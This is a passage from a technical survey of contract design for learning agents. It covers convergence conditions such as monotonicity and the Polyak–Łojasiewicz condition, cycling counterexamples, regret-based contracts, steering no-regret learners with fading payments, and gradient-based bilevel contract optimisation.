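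The proof takes one line when the equilibrium $x^*$ is in the interior, because then $v(x^*)=0$. Under continuous gradient play, half the squared distance to $x^*$ changes at the rate $v(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$. The condition makes this rate at most $-m\|x-x^*\|^2$, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$. Discrete steps of size $\eta$ also converge if $\eta < 2m/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the slopes can change. In the $xy$ game with a charge of $k$, $m=2k$ and $L^2=1+4k^2$, which gives the step-size limit in the table.

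Unequal learning rates don't prevent convergence in continuous time, because the sum of the agents' squared distances from equilibrium, each divided by that agent's learning rate, still falls throughout. Strong monotonicity also lets the principal adjust the contract during training if the principal moves much more slowly than the agents. *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (2024) proves this for one family of contracts.

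It is enough to check that the matrix $J+J^{\mathsf T}$ is negative definite everywhere, with a margin that stays away from zero. For two agents with one number each, let the curvatures of their payoffs in their own choices be $-a$ and $-b$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the off-diagonal entries of $J$. The test then requires $a$ and $b$ to be positive and

$$4ab > (p+q)^2.$$

If the agents affect each other only through a payment from one to the other, $p$ and $q$ cancel, and concavity in each agent's own choice is enough to pass the test. With a shared bonus, $p$ and $q$ add up. The common-payoff example in the previous section has $a=b=1$ and $p=q=-2$, so it fails the test because $4ab=4$ is less than $(p+q)^2=16$.

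Potential games need not be monotone. Their agents cannot circle, but they may have several resting points to choose from.

### Payoffs that are well behaved in outputs

Neural networks rarely satisfy these conditions in their parameters, but they may still satisfy them in their outputs. *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) defines a hidden game as one in which each agent adjusts parameters $\theta_i$, which determine an output $\chi_i(\theta_i)$, and payoffs depend only on the outputs. The game is hidden monotone if it is monotone as a game in the outputs.

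The map from parameters to outputs must have no critical points, meaning an agent can always move its output in any direction by slightly changing its parameters. Otherwise, false resting points appear. For example, if an agent's output is the cube of its single parameter, the parameter stops changing if it reaches zero, whatever the contract.

Plain gradient steps distort the hidden game even when the map is well behaved. With one parameter and one output per agent, the output moves at the speed

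$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \chi_i'(\theta_i)^2\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i},$$

so an agent slows down wherever its output responds weakly to its parameter. Sakos and colleagues remove the distortion by rescaling the gradient. In this simple case they divide it by $\chi_i'(\theta_i)^2$, and the outputs then follow ordinary gradient play. The rescaling makes a large difference to the logistic agent from the worked calculations, which had an advantage of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.001. With exact slopes it reaches even odds after about 5 units of time instead of 10,100. Its first moves in $z$ must be enormous, however, so discrete steps have to be very small at the start.

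Sakos and colleagues extend the method to networks with many parameters and outputs and to any number of agents. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the error falls geometrically with exact gradients and in proportion to $1/t$ with noisy ones. Earlier work that they review found that plain gradient play can fail in several ways when the hidden game has the $xy$ form. But it converges from almost all starts in certain two-agent games that are hidden strictly monotone, though the proof covers only continuous time and agents whose parameters each affect a single output.

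Contract payments depend on outputs, not on parameters. A curvature payment on outputs can therefore make the hidden game strongly monotone, whatever the network's internal structure, but whether training then converges depends on the network and the optimiser.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which no rescaling is needed. It covers two-agent zero-sum games between networks with one hidden layer. Each agent's own part of the payoff must be strongly concave in its outputs, and the interaction must be linear in each agent's outputs. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The main difficulty is that the map from weights to outputs can become nearly degenerate during training. The proof bounds how far the weights move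 and shows that they stay in a region where this does not happen.

The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the input dimension. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is ten million units, ignoring constant factors. The result shows that networks trained without special rules can converge, but few practical networks are wide enough for it to apply.

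### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A weaker requirement concerns each agent's own slope. Agent $i$'s payoff satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if there is a $\mu>0$ such that, at every joint choice,

$$\frac12\left\|\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}\right\|^2 \ge \mu\left(\max_{x_i'} u_i(x_i',x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\right),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' choices. The bracket is the agent's gap, the amount it could gain by switching to its best response. The slope can therefore be small only if the gap is small too, which rules out false peaks and long flat stretches.

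If the other agents keep their actions fixed, the gap between a gradient agent's payoff and its best possible payoff shrinks at a rate equal to the square of the payoff's slope. Under the PL condition, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$, even if the payoff is not concave. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the payoff is $-4y^2-10\sin^2 y$ when the other agent chooses zero. This function curves upwards around $y=\pi/2$ but has only one peak.

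Mourrat proves that a smooth, non-constant payoff in one variable on a bounded interval satisfies the PL condition exactly when it curves strictly downwards at every point of zero slope. Repairing a contract to meet this condition can therefore take a much smaller penalty than making the payoff concave. The two-peaked payoff from the first section has a false peak at effort 2 and the intended peak at 8. If the principal charges $k(x-8)^2$, making the payoff concave requires $k$ of about 0.22, while removing the false peak, and so satisfying the PL condition, requires only about 0.024.

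But common policies do not satisfy the condition. When a logistic agent rarely takes the intended action, its slope $D\pi(1-\pi)$ is close to zero while its gap $D(1-\pi)$ is not. With $D=0.1$ and $\pi=0.001$, $\mu$ can be at most $5\times10^{-8}$.

### Several agents without false peaks

Chao and Jalal Etesami call a game $n$-sided PL if each of its $n$ agents satisfies this condition, given the others' choices. Every stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium, since a zero slope implies a zero gap. The linear-quadratic games of the previous section are $n$-sided PL if the agents' policies stay bounded and the starting states vary in all directions.

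There may still be several equilibria. In one of their examples, two agents share the payoff

$$-2(x_1x_2-1)^2-2(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Each agent's payoff has a single peak for every choice by the other agent, but $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$ are all equilibria, and $(0,0)$ is a saddle. Agents whose initial choices have a positive sum end at $(1,1)$, and those whose initial choices have a negative sum end at $(-1,-1)$. In a variant with an extra term, the two attracting equilibria have different payoffs, so the starting point determines whether the agents reach the better one.

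Gradient play can also fail to reach an equilibrium when there is only one. This happens in the common-payoff example, which is $n$-sided PL if the agents' ranges are unlimited. Chao and Etesami report a similar failure in a game whose payoffs contain small sine and cosine terms. Moving one randomly chosen agent at a time did not reach the game's only equilibrium, which is also a saddle.

Gradient play can fail to converge because an agent that follows its slope closes its own gap but may widen the gaps of others. The sum of all the agents' gaps is zero exactly at the equilibria. Chao and Etesami prove geometric convergence, with one random agent moving at a time, if the total widening is always at most a fraction $\kappa<1$ of the total closing. In the common-payoff example, when the agents move apart along the line $x_1=-x_2$, each widens the other's gap by twice as much as it closes its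 own.

The proposed remedy adds a correction to each agent's step, based on how that step affects the other agents' gaps. In one of the correction's three forms, every agent moves in the direction that reduces the sum of the gaps. This form converged to the saddle equilibrium at a geometric rate from every starting point tested. A principal that observed all choices and knew all payoffs could in theory use payments to produce the same steps, by making each agent's total payoff equal to minus the sum of the gaps. This would require a great deal of information, and the sum of the gaps may itself have local minima that are not global minima.

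### Mourrat's counterexample

Mourrat proves that gradient play in zero-sum games need not converge, even when both agents satisfy the PL condition. Yang and colleagues show that under this condition every stationary point is a global equilibrium, and the kind of saddle found in common-payoff games cannot occur.

In this game, each agent chooses a number between −1 and 1, and agent 1 pays agent 2 a smooth payoff $f$. The only stationary point is the origin, and both agents satisfy the PL condition. Yet from every starting point in some open set, continuous gradient play repeats a closed loop for ever. Cycling is therefore not limited to rare starting points, and a small disturbance only moves the agents to a neighbouring loop.

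Close to the origin, up to a change of scale, the payment is

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.2531.$$

This is the $xy$ game with a built-in curvature payment, so agents that start there spiral in. Farther out, Mourrat bends the level lines of $f$ so that gradient play preserves a fourth-degree polynomial in $x$ and $y$ whose level curves are closed loops around the origin. Throughout the construction, each agent's slope is zero only along one straight line through the origin, and the agent's payoff curves downwards along that line. The PL condition therefore holds by the test above.

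Gradient play converges near the equilibrium in this example because the game is zero-sum and satisfies the PL condition. Under that condition, each agent's payoff curves strictly downwards in its own choice at the equilibrium, except in the trivial case of a constant payoff. In a zero-sum game, this curvature makes nearby play converge to the equilibrium. The contract would therefore pass both the eigenvalue test and a check of each agent's payoff for false peaks, even though gradient play fails to converge from farther away.

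Mourrat also strengthens the example so that one agent's payoff is strongly concave. If both payoffs were strongly concave, the game would be strongly monotone, because the payment's cross terms cancel in $J+J^{\mathsf T}$. The loops can exist only because the other agent's payoff curves upwards in places away from its peak, and the interaction keeps carrying the agents through them.

The theorem covers only continuous time. Mourrat expects the same result for small discrete steps but does not prove it, partly because his loops do not attract nearby trajectories. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, constructs an attracting cycle that also traps agents taking small discrete steps, whether they move simultaneously or in turn. In that game, however, only one agent satisfies the PL condition. For two-sided PL games, the evidence from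 discrete training is so far empirical. Yang and colleagues report that agents with equal learning rates may fail to reach an equilibrium, even when those rates are small.

### Separating the agents' speeds

Making one agent learn much faster than the other restores convergence in two-sided PL games. The fast agent stays close to its best response, so the slow agent in effect climbs a fixed function, its own payoff against a best-responding opponent. That function also satisfies the PL condition, so all its local maxima are global.

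Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, proves this for continuous time. His choice of speeds makes the fast agent

$$10\left(\frac{L_{xy}}{\mu_y}\right)^2$$

times as fast as the slow one, where $L_{xy}$ measures the strength of the interaction and $\mu_y$ is the fast agent's PL constant. A weighted sum of the two agents' errors then falls exponentially from every start. In Mourrat's game the formula gives a ratio of at least 156, since the interaction is at least 1 and the PL constant at most 0.2531, though a smaller ratio might be enough. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for alternating discrete steps. With noisy gradients and constant steps, the agents reach only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and steps that shrink over time are needed to close the remaining distance.

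Large ratios seem hard to avoid in general. Ha shows that if only the fast agent satisfies the PL condition, the ratio must grow with the square of the condition number, which is the largest rate at which slopes can change divided by the PL constant. If the ratio grows more slowly than that, there is a game in which no schedule of non-increasing steps converges. If the ratio is far larger, training time grows in proportion to it because the slow agent barely moves. With a condition number of 100, the fast agent must learn thousands of times as fast as the slow one, up to a constant that Ha does not try to make precise.

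The principal may have some influence over how fast each agent learns. Multiplying an agent's whole payoff by ten makes a plain gradient agent learn ten times as fast without changing its best responses. But the agents' payments then no longer balance, so the principal has to cover the difference. Optimisers that normalise gradients, such as Adam, also cancel most of the effect.

### Controlling the interaction

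A designer who checks each agent separately can thus remove every false peak and still have agents that circle or diverge. The contract must also limit how strongly one agent's choice changes the slope of another's payoff, relative to how strongly each agent's own payoff pulls it towards its best response.

The simplest way to ensure convergence is to pay each agent only for its own output. If the agents do not otherwise affect each other, each faces a separate problem, and the PL condition is enough for them all to converge at any ratio of speeds. Where the payments have to link the agents, smaller links are safer, as the threshold of 0.354 illustrates. Where a strong link is unavoidable, the curvature payment must do more than remove false peaks. In the two-peaked example, the charge of 0.024 is enough for an agent on its own. If a side payment proportional to the product of their choices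 links two such agents, the principal needs the charge of about 0.22 to be sure that they settle, and a shared bonus requires a larger charge. A side payment also moves the point at which they settle, unless the principal measures both choices in the product from the intended effort.

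## Learning theory: contracts for agents with regret guarantees

The results so far depend on details a principal may not know, such as the agent's starting point, its step size and how it turns parameters into choices. Learning theory drops most of these details and assumes only that the agent does well on average, judged in hindsight. If this assumption holds, the principal doesn't need to know the agent's algorithm. However, agents trained by gradient steps may not meet it, even though they are described as learning.

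### Regret, and which gradient rules keep it low

Suppose the principal and the agent interact for $T$ rounds. The agent's payoff function in round $t$ is $u_t$, which changes when the contract or the other agents change, and the agent takes action $a_t$. Its external regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\bigr),$$

the amount by which the best single action would have beaten it. For a no-regret learner, regret per round goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the sequence of payoff functions. Swap regret is more demanding. It compares the agent with every rule $\phi$ that replaces each action by another, such as "work whenever you idled":

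$$\max_\phi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(u_t(\phi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\bigr).$$

Low swap regret implies low external regret, because "always take action $a$" is one of these rules.

A third property is being mean-based, which means the agent rarely takes an action that would have paid much less in total so far than another action. In Guruganesh and colleagues' definition, the agent takes an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

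Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta U}$, where $U$ is the action's total payoff so far and $\eta$ is a step size. It is both no-regret and mean-based.

Projected gradient ascent adds $\eta$ times the payoffs directly to the action probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is also no-regret when $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. But it is not mean-based. Once an action has probability 1, further good payoffs cannot raise that probability, so the agent keeps no record of how far ahead the action is. If payoffs then reverse, the agent abandons the action within $O(1/\eta)$ rounds, long before its cumulative payoff falls behind that of another action.

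The ordinary softmax gradient multiplies each score's change by the action's current probability. With two actions and small steps, the policy still depends only on the difference between their totals, and the rule is both no-regret and mean-based. With three actions it can fail on both counts. Let the agent start with equal probabilities and face these payoffs:

| Length of stage (units of time) | A pays | B pays | C pays |
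|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Always taking A would have earned 3,000, but the agent earns about 1,990. A and B have the same payoff in the second stage, yet the probability of A falls from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 33,000, because B's score rises while A's barely changes. A would then need more than 16,000 units to reach even odds. Longer stages do not help, because the recovery time grows faster than the stage length. Applying any of the following results to a softmax agent with more than two actions therefore requires a separate argument.

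### Paying for a while, then stopping

Guruganesh and colleagues ask how a principal should pay a mean-based agent over time. In their leading example, success is worth 1 to the principal. Idling costs the agent nothing and never succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The smallest fixed share that induces moderate effort is 1/3, and the smallest that induces high effort is 2/3. Either share gives the principal an expected profit of 1/3 per round, and no fixed contract does better.

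Now suppose there are 12,000 rounds, and the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 6,000 and nothing afterwards. The agent chooses high effort in the first half, by the end of which high and moderate effort each have a cumulative payoff of about 1,000, against zero for idling. Without pay, high effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses 1/6. High effort falls behind moderate effort almost at once, but moderate effort takes the full 6,000 remaining rounds to fall to idling's total of zero. The agent therefore works at moderate effort, unpaid, until the end, and loses the 1,000 it earned in the first half. The principal nets 2,000 in the first half and 3,000 in the second, or 5/12 per round, which is 5/4 of what the best fixed contract gives.

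A mean-based agent best-responds to the average contract it has received so far. The average share stays near 2/3 while the principal pays, then falls to 1/3 by the last round. As it falls, the agent moves through its actions in order. By contrast, the temporary bonus in the worked calculations relied on a local peak to hold the agent in place.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that paying a fixed share and then nothing is optimal against mean-based agents when the principal uses only linear contracts. While the agent's action stays the same, the principal can replace varying shares with their average at no loss. Instead of lowering the share gradually, it can do at least as well by paying the full share for longer and then paying nothing. In the best plan, the average share starts and ends at values where the agent is indifferent between two actions, so trying every pair of such values finds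 the plan. The result also holds when the principal starts with any fixed contract and only scales its payments up or down. It fails when the principal can choose payments freely. In one example with four actions and four outcomes, the principal earns at most 0.753 per round from a fixed contract followed by zero pay, but at least 0.764 from another dynamic contract.

The agent's loss in the first example is not inevitable. Its average payoff is what a best responder would get from the final average contract, so it gains whenever that average is more generous than the best fixed contract. A small example, not taken from the literature, has three jobs in addition to idling:

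| Job | Value to principal | Cost to agent | Smallest share that induces it | Principal nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 40 | 32 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Large | 80 | 70 | 0.95 | 4 |

The best fixed contract pays the agent a share of 0.10 and leaves it with a payoff of zero. If the principal instead pays a share of 0.95 for the first 18/19 of the time and then pays nothing, the agent does the large job while paid and the medium job afterwards. The principal's average payoff is 5.9 and the agent's is 4. Both gain because most of the available surplus is lost under the fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a family of such games in which total welfare rises by a factor proportional to the number of actions, and the agent's payoff rises by a factor proportional to the logarithm of that number.

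The method requires knowing when the relationship will end. In the 12,000-round example, the principal finishes 1,000 ahead of the best fixed contract. If the game continues and the principal still pays nothing, the agent idles, and the lead is gone by round 15,000. The principal could keep the lead by offering 1/3 from round 12,000 onwards, but the lead would shrink towards zero as a proportion of its earnings. More generally, the extra profit comes from letting the average contract fall, and the principal has to pay to raise it again. The paper proves that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no strategy can keep a given percentage advantage over the best fixed contract at all of them. For a limited range, if a dynamic contract beats the fixed one at all, some advantage always remains, but it may be tiny.

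An agent that uses projected gradient ascent largely avoids the exploitation. With a step size of 0.01, an agent at high effort takes 600 rounds to become idle after pay stops. A principal who stops paying once, at the best moment, gains about 89 successes over the best fixed contract, however long the relationship has lasted.

### Agents with low swap regret

The agent that works unpaid for 6,000 rounds has no external regret, since no single action would have earned it more than zero in total. But it would have earned 1,000 more by idling whenever it chose moderate effort, so its swap regret is large.

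Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, bound how much a principal can gain by exploiting an agent's swap regret. Let $V^*$ be the principal's best payoff against an agent that always best responds. If the agent has no private information and its swap regret is $S$ after $T$ rounds, the principal's average payoff can exceed $V^*$ by at most a constant times $S/T$, even if the principal knows the agent's algorithm and changes its strategy every round. A principal that keeps to one suitable strategy gets an average payoff of at least $V^*$ minus a constant times $\sqrt{R/T}$ from any agent with external regret $R$.

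The square root reflects how much the principal can lose from the agent's small mistakes. An average regret of 0.0001 allows the agent to take, in 1 per cent of rounds, an action that is only 0.01 worse for it but may lose the principal the whole value of the project. Optimal contracts often leave the agent nearly indifferent between such actions, so the principal can earn less than expected for a long time even when the agent's regret is low.

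Low swap regret does not always benefit the agent. In the example with three jobs, it would push the principal back towards the fixed share of 0.10, and the agent would get about 0 instead of 4. The cap also does not hold in general when the agent has private information, as bidders in auctions do.

### Steering several agents with payments that fade

With several agents, low regret does not determine which equilibrium they reach, or even that they reach one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, add a mediator that observes play and makes non-negative payments. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. An agent that plays its target action receives

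$$\beta + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any other agent deviates,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and an agent that does not receives nothing. When everyone else plays the target, the agent's own target action is already a best response, and the small bonus $\beta$ makes it strictly better. When someone else deviates, another action might pay up to 1 more, but the compensation of 1 covers this. The target action is therefore dominant by at least $\beta$.

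An agent that deviates in $k$ rounds has regret of at least $\beta k$. If its regret is at most $R$, it deviates at most $R/\beta$ times, so the large compensation payments become rare. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the routine cost but allows more deviations, and the best $\beta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{R/T}$. When regret grows like $\sqrt T$, average payments and the frequency of deviations both fall like $T^{-1/4}$. Total payments grow without limit, but more slowly than $T$. Convergence is slow. For two agents with regret $\sqrt T$, the paper's bound on the average payment to each is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million.

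If each agent already does strictly better by following the target when the others do, the mediator does not need $\beta$. In the team example with a bonus of 0.3, a principal that sees who works can pay a lone worker an extra 0.12, which makes working better by 0.06 whatever the partner does. Agents that use multiplicative weights have a regret of roughly 830 after a million rounds, so each shirks in at most about 14,000 rounds. The extra payments total at most about 1,700 per agent and stop once both work.

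No fixed total budget is enough to steer all no-regret learners to a good equilibrium. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this using a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. Their agents play the bad one whenever it remains an equilibrium under the payments, and a fixed budget lets the mediator disrupt it only a limited number of times. These agents are a worst case, and a temporary bonus can be enough for gradient agents, but low regret alone does not guarantee that it will be.

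What the mediator must observe depends on the game. If each agent makes one choice per round, seeing the actions is enough. In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the path that play took, and not what an agent would have done elsewhere. The mediator must then pay compensation in situations that arise rarely, and these payments must be large to have any effect. No constant limit on payments per round works for all such games. Steering is possible if the limit grows like $T^{1/8}$, but average payments and deviations then fall only like $T^{-1/8}$. Steering to an equilibrium in which agents randomise may also require the mediator to send them private advice. All versions require somebody to observe behaviour, which the hidden-action model rules out.

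### Learning the agents' payoffs first

To choose a good target, the mediator needs to know what the agents want. Zhang, Chen and colleagues extend the 2024 steering method to a mediator that starts without this knowledge.

A principal can infer a learning agent's preferences by dividing a fixed total of offered payments among the actions and, after each round, lowering the offer for the action the agent took. The agent keeps moving toward the best-paid action, and on average the offers come to offset its own preferences. If the agent values action A 0.3 more than B and the offers total 2, the average offers approach 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. The principal can calculate the difference from these averages, but not the absolute payoffs, which don't affect behaviour. Raising the pay for one action until the agent switches can give a misleading estimate, because a learning agent also responds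 to past payments.

With several agents, the principal pays all but one of them to follow signals, so that their actions stay fixed while it measures the remaining agent's payoffs. If the agents have low regret for each signal separately, the signals also keep the agents' earlier experience from affecting each measurement. Learning every payoff difference to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of joint actions, which is 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each. The principal then steers the agents to the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff net of payments. Its average payoff over $T$ rounds is within order $T^{-1/4}$ of that optimum, and no strategy can guarantee a higher limiting average payoff against every set of no-regret learners.

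### What happens when payoffs are not concave

All of these results assume the agent chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions, so expected payoffs are linear in those probabilities. A gradient agent that adjusts its action directly can have high regret when its payoff is non-concave, even under a fixed contract. In the two-peaked example, the agent that settles at effort 2 gets 2.31 per round instead of 4, so its regret grows by 1.69 every round.

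*Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) explains why no better learning rule can fix this in general. A no-regret learner that faced the same payoff function every round would eventually find its global maximum, and finding the global maximum of an arbitrary non-concave function is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The difficulty comes from dimension. An agent can try a grid of values if effort is a single number, as the language-model agents of Sreenivas and Larson did, but a grid over the weights of a neural network has too many points to try.

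The steering rule also fails for an agent that follows the gradient. A bonus for choosing exactly effort 8 makes that effort more attractive to an agent that compares actions, but it doesn't change the slope at effort 2.

Even the target equilibrium can be hard to compute. Cai and colleagues compare what is known about different kinds of equilibrium in games with non-concave payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents' choices follow a joint distribution, such as the record of all past play, and no agent gains by using a rule to replace its own choices with others. PPAD-hard problems always have a solution, but computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient way to compute it.

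| Kind of equilibrium | Always exists? | Difficulty of finding one, or deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, without randomising | No | NP-hard |
| Nash with randomising, or correlated | Yes | NP-hard |
| Strict local Nash | No | NP-hard |
| Local Nash, judged by slopes only | Yes | PPAD-hard |
| No gain from a finite list of deviations | Yes | Efficient, to any accuracy |
| No gain from small fixed shifts | Yes | Efficient, up to an error that depends on the size of the shift |

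The chasing game from the first section, where one agent gains from distance and the other from closeness, has a Nash equilibrium only if agents can randomise. In one equilibrium, the first agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second picks 1/2. But a gradient agent whose parameters encode a single number cannot represent that random choice. In other games, an equilibrium may require randomising over infinitely many choices.

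### Weaker guarantees that survive

One response is to require only that slopes be small. Hazan and colleagues average the agent's payoff functions over the last $w$ rounds and take the slope of that average at the agent's current choice. They define local regret as the sum of the squares of these slopes over all rounds. The averaging is necessary because an adversary that flips the direction of the payoff at random can keep the current slope large whatever the agent does. Their algorithm takes gradient steps on the averaged payoff until the slope is small, and local regret per round then falls like $1/w^2$. If all agents in a game do this, then in at least one round every agent has a small slope against the others' recent play. Agents can meet this condition without settling. For example, two agents can circle an equilibrium and still meet it if the window covers whole laps, because the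 slopes average to zero.

Cai and colleagues give a guarantee for ordinary projected gradient steps. Take the record of play and let one agent shift all its choices by the same vector, of length at most $\delta$, staying within its range. After a number of rounds of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a suitable step size, no such shift would have raised the agent's average payoff by more than

$$\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\delta^2 L,$$

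where $L$ bounds how fast the slope of its payoff changes. Concavity is not required, and neither is any condition on the starting point. The price is a weak test. In the two-peaked example $L$ is about 3.6, so for shifts of up to 0.1 the second term is about 0.018. An agent resting at effort 4, the bottom of the valley, could gain only 0.002 by such a shift. Efforts 2, 4 and 8 therefore all pass. A sharper test is out of reach in general: if agents may use any small deviation, making the error shrink faster than $\delta^2$ is NP-hard, even with one agent.

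Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, work with the slopes directly. They look for a distribution over joint choices $x$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every allowed deviation $\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x)\cdot\bigl(\phi(x_i)-x_i\bigr)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the deviations are linear functions of the agent's choice, an algorithm can find such a distribution in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and the digits of accuracy. The payoffs need not have continuous slopes. If the deviations can be arbitrary functions of the whole joint choice, the problem becomes PPAD-hard. The deviations may be large, but the condition values them by extending the current slope in a straight line, so it too can hold far from a higher peak. In one of the paper's examples, the payoff is $1+8x^3-6x^4$, which has its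 maximum of 3 at $x=1$. The point $x=0$ satisfies the condition exactly because the slope there is also zero, but its payoff is only 1.

Finite lists of deviations are more useful to a designer, because they can include deviations of any size. Cai and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps an agent's regret low against any such list. It learns which deviations would have helped, applies a random sequence of them to an arbitrary starting choice, and plays one of the choices along the way. Suppose the list for the two-peaked agent consists of 100 fixed efforts, including 8. By the paper's bound, the agent's average payoff over a million rounds is at least 3.9 with 99 per cent probability, wherever it starts. But the agent has to evaluate its payoff at every effort on the list in every round, which takes much more computation than a gradient step.

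### What a designer could promise

When agents choose among a few actions by a rule with proven low regret, a designer that observes those actions can guarantee that average behaviour will approach the target from any starting point and that average payments will approach zero. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so agents may still deviate occasionally, and it would be unwise to rely on it where a single deviation does great damage.

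For gradient-trained agents with non-concave payoffs, the designer can guarantee only that the record of play will pass tests like the small-shift test. Play that is stuck at a false peak also passes these tests, so passing them does not ensure that the agents will reach the intended behaviour or that steering payments will fade.

A developer could recover part of the stronger guarantee by training several policies separately and letting a low-regret rule choose among them. The agent would then do nearly as well as the best of those policies. This helps the principal only if one of them produces the intended behaviour and the contract pays the most for it.

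The designer can also measure regret instead of assuming a bound on it. If the intended action pays at least $m$ more than every alternative in every round, the fraction of rounds in which the agent deviates is at most its average regret divided by $m$. This follows from the definition of regret and holds for any learning rule and any payoff function. When the choice is continuous, nearby alternatives pay almost the same, so the bound covers only choices that pay at least $m$ less than the intended action. An agent stuck at effort 2 would have a regret of 1.69 per round, which is too large to attribute to slow convergence. To calculate regret, the designer must know what the agent actually earned and what the intended action would have paid it, including its cost of effort.

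## Contracts adjusted while the agents train

A principal that can watch its agents train can start with a rough contract and correct it along the way. Each correction requires some idea of how the agents will react to a small change in payment. The principal can calculate how the change would move the agents' resting point or alter their next training step, or it can skip these calculations and adjust payments slowly by a simple rule. The guarantees for all of these methods weaken or disappear when the agents have several attractors.

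### Following the resting point

Suppose an agent's payoff is $u(x,t)$ and the principal's is $V(x,t)$, where $t$ is some feature of the contract, such as a bonus. For each $t$ the agent trains until it reaches a resting point $x^*(t)$, where its slope $u_x$ is zero (subscripts stand for partial derivatives). The slope stays at zero as $t$ varies, so

$$u_{xx}\,\frac{dx^*}{dt} + u_{xt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dx^*}{dt} = -\frac{u_{xt}}{u_{xx}}.$$

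The principal then changes $t$ in the direction of its own total slope, $V_t + V_x\,dx^*/dt$. The problem is nested, or bilevel, because the principal's optimisation contains the agent's.

The formula follows only the branch of stationary points that the agent currently occupies. In the earlier example of a bonus $w$ for success, the success probability is $3a^2-2a^3$ and effort costs $0.9a$, which gives

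$$\frac{da}{dw} = \frac{a(1-a)}{w(2a-1)}.$$

On the upper branch this is 0.47 at a bonus of 0.8 and 1.28 at 0.65. It becomes infinite at 0.6, where the peak and the valley merge at effort 1/2 and the second derivative is zero. The branch does not exist below 0.6. The formula also applies at the valley, where it gives a negative number, so a principal that did not check the sign of $u_{xx}$ could conclude that higher pay reduces effort.

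Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, the bonus starts at 0.8, and the agent starts at effort 0.75. If the principal adjusts the bonus in small steps and lets the agent settle after each one, the bonus falls to about 0.644 and effort to 0.63. The final bonus is close to the long-run bonus of 0.65 in the worked calculations. That bonus suits only gradient agents that are already working hard enough.

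If the principal's step size is too large, the agent can stop working. At a bonus of 0.8, the slope of the principal's payoff is −0.74, so a step of size 0.3 cuts the bonus to 0.58. The agent's payoff then no longer has a peak at positive effort, so effort falls to zero. The success curve is flat there, so the slope of the principal's payoff is also zero and gradient steps no longer raise the bonus.

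With several agents, the Jacobian $J$ replaces $u_{xx}$, and the formula gives an answer wherever $J$ is invertible, including at saddles. In the common-payoff game from the section on stability, suppose the principal pays agent 1 an extra $t$ per unit of its choice. The formula gives a fall of $t/3$ in agent 1's choice and a rise of $2t/3$ in agent 2's, but in practice the agents drift away from the saddle.

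*Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) turns the nested approach into a general-purpose program. After each change to the contract, a simulated agent takes at most 50 uphill steps from its previous action. The program then computes the response derivative without inverting the matrix of second derivatives, which would take a lot of computation for an agent with many choices. The program assumes that the agent's payoff curves downwards at the resting point.

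They first tested it on six models with known solutions. In the best known, the agent receives a salary plus a share $b$ of noisy output, and effort $a$ costs it $ca^2/2$. The agent settles at $b/c$, and the optimal share is

$$b = \frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the agent's risk aversion and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The program recovered the optimal contract for values of $r$ and $c$ from 0.001 to 100. However, the agent's payoff in all six models is a downward parabola in each choice, so there is only one branch to follow.

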